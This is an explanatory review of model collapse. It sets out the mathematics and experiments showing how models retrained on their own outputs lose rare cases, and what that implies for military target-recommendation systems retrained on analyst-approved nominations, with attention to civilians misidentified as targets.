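# Model collapse and targeting systems retrained on their own approved nominations

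## What it means to retrain a targeting model on its own approved nominations

Model collapse is the loss of rare cases, variety or accuracy that occurs when developers train models over several rounds on data that earlier models made. In each round, which papers on the subject usually call a "generation", developers train a model, use it, and collect the data for the next one. Most of the research concerns generative models, which write text or make images. These tend to lose the rare cases in their data, known as the tail, early on.

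Armed forces also use target-recommendation models, which score people, vehicles or buildings and propose some of them as military targets. Human analysts accept or refuse each proposal. If developers retrain the model on the accepted proposals, its past output shapes its successor, much as it does with generative models, and it is reasonable to worry about a similar result. The successor might lose rare cases, and it might first lose the ability to tell a fighter from a civilian who resembles one. Whether this happens depends largely on exactly what information passes from one model to the next.

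### From labels to nominations

For a long time, specialists wrote the rules of decision-support software by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach that replaced this, in which developers expose a system to large volumes of data and it picks up patterns from them. Each training example usually pairs a record of the case, made up of features, with a label, which is the answer attached to the example, here "target" or "not a target". For a person, the features might be the pattern of phone calls and how often the person moves house; for a vehicle, its shape and its route. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible.

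The model therefore learns what counts as a "target" entirely from the labels. Deng (2023) explains in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that labels tell a model what the data mean, which it would otherwise have to infer and might get wrong. But a model cannot check a label against the person it describes. If developers assume that members of some group are more likely to be a threat, that assumption enters the data set and the model learns it as a pattern. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds that outsiders can see very little of the assumptions in military data sets.

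The range of training examples matters as much as their labels. Deng recounts an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a model did badly on images taken from directly overhead and better as the camera angle flattened. The researchers' likely explanation was that they had trained it on pictures taken from the ground.

Once trained, the model gives each new case a score, say between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the examples labelled "target". A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 per cent chance that the person is a fighter. Somebody then sets a threshold, and every case that scores above it becomes a nomination, or possible target. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people in a district score above a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch more of the fighters but also more civilians. Training cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that is a choice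 about which errors to accept. Israel's Lavender system, as Wood and colleagues describe it from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, works broadly like this, ranking people by a risk score and flagging those at the top.

### From decisions back to labels

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect. Nominations belong mainly to the second phase. A nomination is only a proposal, and a false one does harm only if people act on it, so much depends on the analyst who approves or rejects it.

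*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes what such a person might see on screen. In its scenario, an officer guards a military camp with the help of a system that analyses aerial images. The display shows the system's confidence, the features that contributed most to its prediction, and a recommendation. In one event, the system gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", with "digging" lower but still quite possible. The officer has to interpret these scores, and can also order countermeasures before any recommendation appears.

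Officers and analysts in this position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the human into a "passive approver". This endangers people on the ground, and it can also degrade the next model more slowly if the analyst's decisions are reused as training data.

*Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (2018) describes a decision loop for public agencies in general. Developers first train a model on pairs of inputs and outputs from earlier decisions. A human then decides with the model's help, the action produces feedback, and bad feedback may lead to retraining. When the loop is applied to targeting, the input is the nominated person's record and the output is the analyst's verdict. An approval becomes the label "target" and a rejection becomes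 "not a target".

Retraining on approved nominations appeals to militaries because good labels are scarce, while analysts' decisions accumulate in the course of ordinary work. In a survey of US defence personnel that Deng cites, only 32 per cent of civilians and 13 per cent of those on active duty said their agency had systems in place to label data effectively. Conditions also change during a war, and Wood and colleagues list the possibility of retraining in changing environments among the potential benefits of these systems.

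Suppose the analysts in the invented district approve 180 of the 200 nominations and reject 20. The other 9,800 people get no verdict. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for the cases an earlier decision picked out. The 20 rejections are useful because each is a hard negative, a "not a target" example that the model had scored as a likely target, and so shows where the model's line is in the wrong place. Developers who store only the approvals lose this information. And if 30 of the 180 approved people were civilians, the next training set labels them "target", and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest.

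A label from someone who has not seen the model's score or recommendation would help to expose such errors. The targeting cycle does not obviously supply one, because its final phase assesses how effective the attack was, not whether the person was a fighter.

Developers can either replace the old data, training only on the latest round, or accumulate it, adding each new round to what they already have. After five rounds like the one above, a replaced training set holds 200 labelled people, all nominated by the most recent model, while an accumulated set holds 1,000 plus the original data.

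### The generative loop and the targeting loop

Both arrangements are data feedback loops, in which a model's outputs enter later training data. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) groups model collapse with other such loops, including echo chambers on social media and feedback that makes algorithms less fair. These loops differ in what the model contributes to the next data set.

| | Generative loop | Targeting loop |
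|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | New text or images | A score for each case, and nominations above a threshold |
| Where the next inputs come from | The model itself, alone or mixed with human-made data | Sensors and intelligence reports |
| Who filters them | Often nobody; sometimes people or another model | The threshold, then an analyst |
| What developers store | The generated text or images | Nominated cases, with the analyst's decision as the label |

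The row about inputs matters most. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the generative case as a mixture in which a share λ of each round's training data comes from the current model and the rest from the original human data. At λ = 1, with no real data in any round, the distribution eventually shrinks to a single outcome, according to the review. Rare cases disappear early, because a phrase that one model produces too seldom is even rarer in the next model's training data.

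A target-recommendation model scores real people. Each month, drones and intercepts bring in new records that include hunters and migrant workers in roughly their true numbers, whatever scores the model gave them the month before. In terms of the mixture, λ for the inputs is therefore zero in every round. Ukraine, for example, uses fresh data of this kind for training. According to cep's think-tank paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that real battlefield data trains the targeting models in Delta, the country's command-and-control platform.

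What the model does affect is the labelled part of the data. Written out, one round's new training examples are

{ (x, the analyst's decision on x) : x comes from the sensors, and score(x) ≥ threshold }

The model enters this expression through the condition, because its score decides which cases get a label. It may also enter through the analyst's decision, because an analyst with automation bias partly copies the score. If every analyst ignored the score, the model would enter only through the condition. If every analyst approved everything, the human-approved labels would just repeat the model's earlier outputs, and the loop would be about as closed as a loop on real inputs can be.

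The model can still influence its own inputs, since commanders may point their sensors at the people it scored highly. Strikes and displacement also change who lives in the district, and developers can reintroduce the generative loop by adding generated examples to the training set. Even so, a system that runs on real sensor data keeps receiving rare cases, unlike a generative model trained on its own output. The danger is that these cases arrive without labels, or with wrong ones.

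### Civilians who resemble targets

A civilian look-alike is a civilian whose recorded features resemble those of a fighter or a military object. Two people whom no one would confuse in person can have nearly identical database records.

Bruun and Bo (2025), in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give examples of such bias. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them heavily. It might class groups of armed men as targets in a place where men carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. A system that searches for temporary command centres might mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity if its training data poorly represented local religious or cultural practices. They argue that the risk is greatest when the enemy wears no uniform, because the target profile must then rely on assumptions about behaviour.

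Look-alikes can be rare in the training data even where they are common in the population. Migrant workers with prepaid phones might well outnumber the fighters in a district and still supply only a handful of labelled examples. That would put them in the tail of the data, where generative models lose accuracy early.

The model would lose the distinction between these civilians and real targets first only if the share of look-alikes it wrongly nominates rose from round to round, and rose sooner or faster than its errors on easier cases. A model that was bad at the distinction from the start and stayed equally bad would be dangerous, but it would not have collapsed. The first model would barely learn the distinction if its labels inherited an older practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. A footnote in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*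 (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) points to studies of this practice.

Analysts' rejections could help a targeting model keep telling look-alikes from real targets. Without them, the analogy with generative models suggests that the model would lose this ability early, because look-alikes are rare. Look-alikes are by definition likely to score highly, so analysts get to examine them, while most ordinary civilians never come up for review. Each correct rejection is a new example of the distinction, which a generator training on its own text doesn't get. The benefit depends largely on whether analysts catch these cases and whether anyone keeps the rejections.

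### Warnings about collapse in defence AI

Several writers have connected model collapse with military AI, though none of them has examined this loop. Deng's 2023 primer came close to the general idea, warning that too much synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generates in place of real observations, can degrade a system. Mantellassi (2024), in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, a report on a UNIDIR seminar, named model collapse and, in a separate part of the report, noted that armed forces increasingly use synthetic data to train models for identification and targeting. His list of military risks includes inherited bias, the re-identification of individuals and deliberate poisoning of the data, but not collapse. He also writes about generated data, whereas this loop involves real observations, such as an intercepted call that an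 analyst has marked "target".

The term "model collapse" reached the defence press in 2026. In April, Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, argued in an opinion piece for the defence news site C4ISRNET that Chinese censorship speeds up collapse in Chinese language models. In his account, the Great Firewall, the state's system of internet controls, keeps independent reporting out of their training data while AI-written text fills the space. Buccino worries about leaders who rely on chatbots for economic or geopolitical advice. He does not discuss models that score people or vehicles.

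Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers*, from May 2026, warns of errors during military engagements, but it reports no test of a targeting model and names neither the Chinese researchers nor any study of theirs. The collapse research it identifies is a conference paper by Quentin Bertrand and co-authors and an article in *Nature*, both about generative models. It also cites a finding by Apple researchers that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on very complex problems, which can happen to a model that has never trained on its own output.

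## How generative models lose rare cases when trained on their own output

Researchers usually study model collapse in a loop with everything else stripped out. They collect n examples from the real world and fit a model to them. Then they draw n new examples from that model, discard the old ones, fit the next model to the new ones, and carry on. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the loop as a recursion, where S₀ is the original data and k counts the rounds:

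Θₖ = fit(Sₖ)

Sₖ₊₁ = n independent draws from the model with parameters Θₖ

The parameters Θ are the numbers that training adjusts. No real data enters after S₀, so anything lost in one round stays lost unless a later model happens to produce it again. Rare cases can be lost during fitting, when the model may smooth them away, and during sampling, when a finite sample may miss them or developers may generate text or images with settings that favour typical output.

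### Samples that miss rare cases

Suppose a type of case makes up 0.1 per cent of a model's output, and developers draw 1,000 examples from that output to train the next model. On average, one example will be of the rare type. But each draw misses it with probability 0.999, so the chance that the training data contains no examples of it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For a type that makes up 1 per cent of the output, the chance is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

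This kind of sampling has no bias against the rare type. If its share is p, the number of examples in the next sample of n follows a binomial distribution with mean np, so the expected share stays at p. Across 1,000 such loops with np = 1, the average after one draw is still one example per loop, but about 368 loops have none, another 368 have one, and the remaining 264 have two or more.

In this idealised setting, a model that has seen no examples of a type gives it a probability of zero, so the next sample cannot contain any and the type never comes back. A loop that still has two or three examples can lose them in a later round. Suresh and colleagues show that every loop eventually either loses the type, with probability 1 − p, or produces nothing else, with probability p, where p is the type's starting share. A type that starts at 0.1 per cent therefore disappears in 999 loops out of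 1,000 and takes over the remaining one. The average share across all the loops stays at 0.1 per cent throughout, so it doesn't show that nearly every loop loses the type.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to all the types at once. Without real data, the loop stops changing only when every example in the data set is identical, so it ends in a single outcome. The paper assumes here that the model fits its data perfectly, so sampling alone is enough to cause collapse.

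It can take a long time, though. Suresh and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the chance that a type is still present after k rounds. If the type occurred c times in the original data, the chance is about

1 − exp(−c · gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

The quantity gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k, so for a rare type the chance of survival is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds. With 1,000 examples per round, the formula gives these figures:

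| Rounds | Chance of survival, one example in the original data | Chance of survival, ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 27% | 96% |
| 10 | 16% | 82% |
| 100 | 2% | 18% |

The time it takes to lose a type is thus roughly proportional to how often the type occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues found that this formula held up well in simple word-sequence models trained on Wikipedia text, which produced a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per round. They obtain a similar result for data that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), where the spread shrinks to nothing over a number of rounds roughly proportional to n, the number of examples per round. With 100 examples per round, their bound puts the spread below a tenth of its original size, with 95 per cent probability, after about 2,100 rounds. With 1,000 examples it takes ten times as long. They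 conclude that collapse through sampling alone is slow when the samples are large. That applies to common types, but a type with a single example can still disappear quickly, because the time depends on the number of examples of that type and not on the size of the data set.

### Models that smooth them away

The models in that calculation count how often each type appears in the training data and give it exactly that share. A neural network instead uses the same parameters for many kinds of case, and training produces a compromise that fits most of the data well.

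Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two ways the fit can go wrong. A model may be too simple to represent the data, however many examples it gets. Their example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two clusters. Or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit the model could represent, for instance because the objective that developers chose rewards something slightly different.

In a made-up example, 98 per cent of cases lie around 0 and 2 per cent around 10, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance as these data has its centre at 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. About 1.7 per cent of the real cases lie above 9, but only about one in six million do under the fitted curve. The small cluster is lost in a single round, and a larger sample would not have prevented this. The curve also places about 5 per cent of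 its cases between 3 and 6, where only 0.13 per cent of the real cases lie. These false cases go into the next training set.

In this example the damage then stops, because the second model trains on data that follow one bell curve and fits them perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues say more generally that if sampling and training are otherwise perfect, a model that is too simple does damage only in the first round. Real loops combine errors from sampling, training and overly simple models, and each new model trains on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were real data. A more flexible model may not fix this, since it can fit the accidents of a small sample as closely as the real pattern.

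Smoothing happens when a model is fitted to data, not when it generates output, so it can also affect a target-recommendation model whose training set has only a few look-alikes among thousands of other people.

### Settings that cut them off

Language models generate text one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding strategy uses those probabilities to choose one. The simplest strategy, pure sampling, draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Developers rarely use it alone, because models often give unlikely tokens too much probability and a single bad token can derail a passage.

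The alternatives all favour typical text. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Beam search follows several candidate passages and keeps the most probable. Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, a threshold that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts at 0.90 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, the model never draws the tokens beyond the cut-off, however much text it generates. A low temperature raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results, which makes likely tokens likelier. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a model that matched the real data perfectly would over-represent typical text if developers used greedy decoding or beam search.

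Unlike chance losses in sampling, this lowers the rare type's expected share. A temperature of 0.9 raises each probability to the power 1/0.9. This cuts the 0.1 per cent type's share to about 0.046 per cent, treating everything else as one alternative. If each new model learns the reduced share exactly and developers keep the same setting, the share drops to 0.02 per cent in the second round and is below one in 100,000 after the fifth.

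Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much the decoding strategy affects model collapse. They cut Wikipedia articles into passages of 512 tokens and had two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, write the second half of each passage from the first. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on these continuations, and repeated the process for nine rounds. They tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. They also scored the variety of wording in the generated text, on a scale where human text scored 89.

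| Decoding strategy | SmolLM2 perplexity, start and round 9 | GPT-2 perplexity, start and round 9 | SmolLM2 variety, round 9 | GPT-2 variety, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13 → 90 | 29 → 83 | 3 | 1 |
| Beam search | 13 → 89 | 29 → 78 | 3 | 11 |
| Pure sampling | 13 → 15 | 29 → 59 | 92 | 100 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 13 → 24 | 29 → 45 | 24 | 25 |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 13 → 19 | 29 → 48 | 57 | 70 |
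| Top-p (p = 0.95) | 13 → 22 | 29 → 49 | 47 | 87 |

Pure sampling almost prevented SmolLM2's predictions from getting worse, while greedy decoding raised its perplexity nearly sevenfold. The seemingly mild temperature setting cut variety by about 70 per cent in both models.

With GPT-2, however, pure sampling preserved variety of wording but gave the worst perplexity of the four strategies that involve chance, and by the ninth round the text bore little resemblance to human writing. This is probably because GPT-2, the older model, gives too much probability to tokens that make no sense, and pure sampling passes these errors on in full. Cutting off the tail removes both real rare cases and the model's mistakes, so how much a loop loses by it depends on how accurate the model's tail was.

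### The experiments that established the effect

The idea of model collapse goes back to *The Curse of Recursion* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), and reached a much wider audience when they published the work in *Nature* the following year. Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They then trained the next model on this artificial data, starting again from the pre-trained version. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

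Fine-tuning on real text improved the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues put the performance it then lost by training on generated text at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every round. The later models mostly wrote text that was highly probable under the first model, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model responded with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

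The researchers suspected that this repetition was causing the collapse. They reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, and the models did even worse, with perplexity double that of the original.

The experiment used beam search, which is a reason to discount the size of these numbers. Beam search was one of the two most damaging decoding strategies that Drayson and colleagues compared, and they dropped it from their later experiments because they found the collapse it caused unrealistic. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes it as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems by 2026.

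Shumailov and colleagues also tested two simpler kinds of model, which they trained from scratch. According to a news summary, *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, one was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell curves, in this case two curves in two dimensions. They ran it for 2,000 rounds, with 1,000 generated examples in each. The other was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and learns to draw new images from such numbers. It generated handwritten digits, based on the standard MNIST collection, for 20 rounds. Both models drifted towards the output that was most probable under their first versions. Shumailov and colleagues caution that how fast a loop collapses, and whether it collapses completely, depends heavily on the particular problem.

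Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, on the MNIST digits. They trained each round's model from scratch, whereas the language models in *Nature* started each round from the same pre-trained version, which may have limited their decline.

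Alemohammad and colleagues varied how strongly each model favoured its most typical images, using the same scale for all the models, where 1 means a model samples faithfully and 0 means it produces only the most typical output. They measured quality by how realistic the generated images were, and diversity by how much of the variety of real images the generated ones covered.

With faithful sampling, both quality and diversity fell over five rounds. Faint cross-hatched patterns, which may come from the generator's design, grew stronger in the faces each round. By the tenth round the digits were illegible. With the dial at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, quality improved but diversity fell faster. By the tenth round of a longer run at 0.8, the digits were all variations on a single set of ten, one for each numeral, but each still looked realistic, so a developer checking images individually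 would not have noticed the problem.

Alemohammad and colleagues' mathematical analysis of bell-curve data connects this to the arithmetic of rare types. The dial multiplies the variance of the model's output in each round, so a setting of 0.7 leaves an expected 17 per cent of the variance after five rounds. At a setting of 1 the expected variance stays the same, but in any one loop the variance still eventually shrinks to zero because estimation errors accumulate. In their experiments, keeping the original real images in every round only slowed the decline, while adding enough new real images stopped it.

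### A stable count over a lost core

These experiments measure variety or realism across the whole output. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, November 2026) follows one rare type through the rounds and distinguishes how many examples of it there are from what they are like. It divides the rare type into a core of its most characteristic examples and a periphery of less typical ones.

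The image experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. T-shirts were the common type and bags the rare one, at 20 per cent of the real data. Each round, a new generator trained on only 128 images. In the setting where the researchers logged the flows round by round, 72 of these were fresh real images and 56 came from the previous generator. The images had no labels. A separate, fixed classifier decided which ones counted as bags. The core consisted of images that the classifier recognised as bags at least as confidently as it did the median real bag, so it included about half of all real bags.

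Zhang and colleagues also distorted the generated images before feeding them back. The generator represents each image by eight numbers, which they shifted at random before turning them into a picture. This noise represents anything that might alter data between one model and the next, and it acts much like smoothing. The images are densest around the most typical bag, so the noise moves more of them out of that region than into it.

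After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than 20 per cent of the generated images as bags, the same as in the real data or slightly more. But the core had shrunk to 57 per cent of its proper share. Without added noise, it shrank only to 82 per cent.

The explanation is that the change in any group's share equals what flows in minus what flows out. Averaged over the rounds, 21.8 per cent of the images that went back into training counted as bags before the noise and 24.0 per cent after it, because the noise led the classifier to label some T-shirts as bags. Over the same step, the core fell from 6.5 per cent of images to 2.8 per cent. In each round the noise pushed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the typical bags out of the core. The classifier presumably still labelled most of these as bags, though they were no longer typical ones.

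A count of bags includes both the core and the periphery, so poorly drawn bags and stray T-shirts can fully offset the loss of typical bags. In the real data, about half of the bags were typical. By the sixth round, bags made up over 20 per cent of all images but typical bags less than 6 per cent, so fewer than three in ten bags were typical. Anyone monitoring the loop by counting bags would have concluded that the rare type was safe. A count of the people a targeting model labels as civilians could mislead in the same way.

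The result is more striking because most of the training data was real. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of clothing types, one level of rarity and two levels of noise, one of which was zero. The pools were also tiny, and a type that makes up a fifth of the data is hardly rare compared with the 0.1 per cent example. The 57 per cent is evidence that a core can disappear while the count stays steady, but it should not be used to estimate how much a larger system would lose.

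Zhang and colleagues also tested 16 settings without noise in which bags were closer to being truly rare, making up between 1.25 and 12.5 per cent of the real data. Each pool contained between 16 and 76 fresh images. They counted a loop as failed if the core had fallen below half its proper share by the sixth round. In 15 of the 16 settings, more than a fifth of the loops failed.

The paper also helps separate the effects of chance in sampling from the effects of fitting the generator. One baseline assumes that each generator reproduces the proportions in its training pool, as the counting models of Suresh and colleagues do. With bags at 20 per cent, no noise, and 8 real images in each pool, this baseline predicted that 22 per cent of loops would fail, but 42 per cent did. With 72 real images, it predicted 4 per cent, and 9 per cent failed. Chance in sampling therefore explains about half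 of the failures in these runs, and the rest seem to come from how the generator learns from a small pool.

How the noise is spread also matters. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, the rare type made up 5 per cent of the data and 40 of the 128 examples were real. Mild noise on every generated point led to failure in 26 per cent of loops. Noise of twice that strength on a quarter of the points, which adds the same variance overall, led to failure in 52 per cent. When the two types were further apart, the mild noise caused more failures than the concentrated noise in the models where failure was not already near certain. The damage therefore depends on where the rare type lies relative to the common one, which a single figure for the quality of the recycled data would not show.

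The paper's main purpose is to forecast such failures without running every loop in full. Zhang and colleagues train many models for one round each, record how the output responds to the number of rare examples in the pool, and chain these responses together mathematically. For nine of ten kinds of model trained on points in the plane, the forecast risk after six rounds differed from the observed risk by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. The exception was a diffusion model that generates points deterministically, with an average error of 16 percentage points. Its output kept changing in character from round to round, and by the sixth, 47 per cent of the points it produced on the rare type's side were outliers. A single-round test can therefore make a model like this look safer than it is.

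## When repeated training on generated data does not cause collapse

In most of the best-known experiments on model collapse, researchers discarded each round's data once the next model had trained on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in this way with accumulating it. The researchers trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on a large collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the original stories and all the generated ones so far.

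Replacing the old stories with generated ones made the models steadily worse at predicting stories they had not seen, at every model size and both temperatures tested. Adding the generated stories to the old ones left the models as good as before or slightly better. Adding stories also makes the data set larger, so the researchers tested replacing the old stories with enough generated ones to match its growing size. Those models got worse too, though more slowly, so the larger quantity explains only part of the benefit.

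### Why keeping the old data helps

Linear regression, where one can follow the errors exactly, shows why. Each case has d features x, and its label is the weighted sum x · w* plus random noise of variance σ², where w* stands for the true weights. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then labels the same T cases, the researchers add fresh noise, and the next model trains on the result. The expected error of the n-th model, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

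replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The n-th round supplies only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the weights 1/n as much as it would alone and adds 1/n² as much squared error. However many rounds there are, the error never rises more than 64 per cent above the first model's, whereas replacing the old data each round doubles the error by the second model.

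This calculation is closer to the targeting loop than the story experiment is, because its cases are real and the model supplies only the labels. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) draw the same distinction between the regression studies and their own work on models that produce whole new examples.

The results for such models are mostly reassuring. Dey and Donoho's *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to exponential families, a class that includes the bell curve and many other standard distributions. Barzilai and Shamir prove that accumulating data can keep every model close to the truth even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Their result requires enough examples in each round, though the number needed rises only slowly with the number of rounds. The models must also be smooth, meaning that small changes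 in their parameters change their output only a little.

Without smoothness, a loop can collapse immediately even if all the original data stay in the training set. In Barzilai and Shamir's example, the real data lie evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3, so there is a fixed chance that at least one of its generated examples lands there. The model family includes distributions with very narrow spikes, and if a stray example does appear, the second model fits its data best by placing a substantial share of its probability in a spike on that example. The construction is artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet their conditions for avoiding collapse, at least approximately.

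### What counts as collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of celebrities' faces. Accumulating data sharply slowed the decline, and the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. The mathematical part of the paper defines "collapse" as error that grows without limit, so a model that stops producing glasses and then doesn't change further has not collapsed by that definition.

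They list four things that researchers call model collapse: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of flaws that earlier models introduced. Schaeffer, a co-author, and others made the same complaint in 2025, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) cites them on the variety of definitions.

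Xu and colleagues give an example in which the definition of collapse matters. When someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own output, the variance shrinks towards zero in almost every run, as in the bell-curve loops of Suresh and colleagues. Yet the expected squared error grows to infinity because a few runs end up with enormous variance, so the average error does not describe the typical run.

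An average can also hide the failure that matters in targeting. Suppose civilian look-alikes make up 1 per cent of the people a model scores, and its error rate on them rises from 10 to 60 per cent. Its overall error rate would rise by only half a percentage point. If the overall rate started at about 1 per cent, this outcome would be compatible with a proof that it rises by no more than 64 per cent.

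### How much of the data must be real

Other researchers fix the size of the training set and ask how much of it has to be real. Quentin Bertrand and co-authors proved that repeated training on a mix of real and generated data can be stable. Barzilai and Shamir describe the proof as covering cases where most of the data in each round is real. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly gives the condition as a small share of synthetic data. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues find that the amount of generated text added must be chosen carefully to stay near the original distribution.

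One real example may be enough to prevent collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a study in *Physical Review Letters* on exponential families. These models always collapsed when trained only on their own output. Adding one data point from outside prevented this, even as the number of generated examples grew without limit. Avoiding collapse does not make a model accurate, however, because one example can hardly teach it what a whole population looks like.

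All of these results treat an example as either real or generated, but a targeting loop pairs real records with labels that the model has influenced. If every real record counts as real data, the loop easily meets all of these conditions. However, the share of labels that the model has not influenced may fall to zero once developers discard the first training set. That share matters more here than the share of real records, because a model trained on a real record with a wrong label still learns the error.

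### Errors that repeat

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse a mixture very much like this one. All their inputs come from the same distribution, but a share p of the labels follows a different rule from the true one. If c² is the average squared difference between the answers the two rules give, the test error with n examples and d features is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

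The first term shrinks as developers collect more data, but the second does not, so beyond some point more data of the same kind no longer helps. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, and they report that a share of generated data as low as 1 per cent can cause it. The effect depends heavily on the size of the data set, however. With 100 features and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a 1 per cent share sets a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at a million examples. A 10 per cent share raises the floor to 0.01, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples.

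Giving the doubtful labels less weight does not solve the problem, because in a large data set the best weight is close to zero, which amounts to discarding them. When small networks were trained on handwritten digits, with the doubtful labels supplied by another network, the error levelled off as the formula predicts. With GPT-2 models trained on stories, generated text slowed improvement, and the researchers expect a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

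Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound and this floor are compatible because they concern different errors. In the regression proof, the n-th model's weights differ from the true ones by a combination of the form

E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n

where Eᵢ is the effect of the noise in round i. The noise is independent from round to round and averages zero, so errors partly cancel, and the total squared error depends on the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which has a limit. Now suppose that each round after the first also pushes the labels in the same direction by the same amount b. Nothing cancels, and the pushes add up to b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That sum has no limit.

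| Models trained so far | Random error, replacing | Random error, accumulating | Repeated push, replacing | Repeated push, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 4 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 9 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 99 | 4.19 |

The random columns give the squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The other columns give the total shift in the weights as a multiple of one round's push. Accumulating data slows the drift greatly, but after a hundred models the weights have moved by more than four pushes and are still moving.

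This drift arises when each round's labels start from the previous model's answers and lean slightly further, as they might if analysts mostly accepted the scores and erred towards "target" when in doubt. If the labels instead follow one fixed wrong rule regardless of the scores, the model moves towards that rule and stops there. It moves more slowly when the original data set is larger. Suppose the original labels are correct and every later label follows the wrong rule. If the original set is as large as one round, then after five rounds five-sixths of the labels are wrong, and the squared error, p²c², is 69 per cent of what it would be with no correct labels. If the original set is ten times as large as a round, the figure is 11 per cent after five rounds and reaches 69 per cent only after fifty. Keeping old data therefore delays the error, and a large, well-labelled first data set delays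 it much longer.

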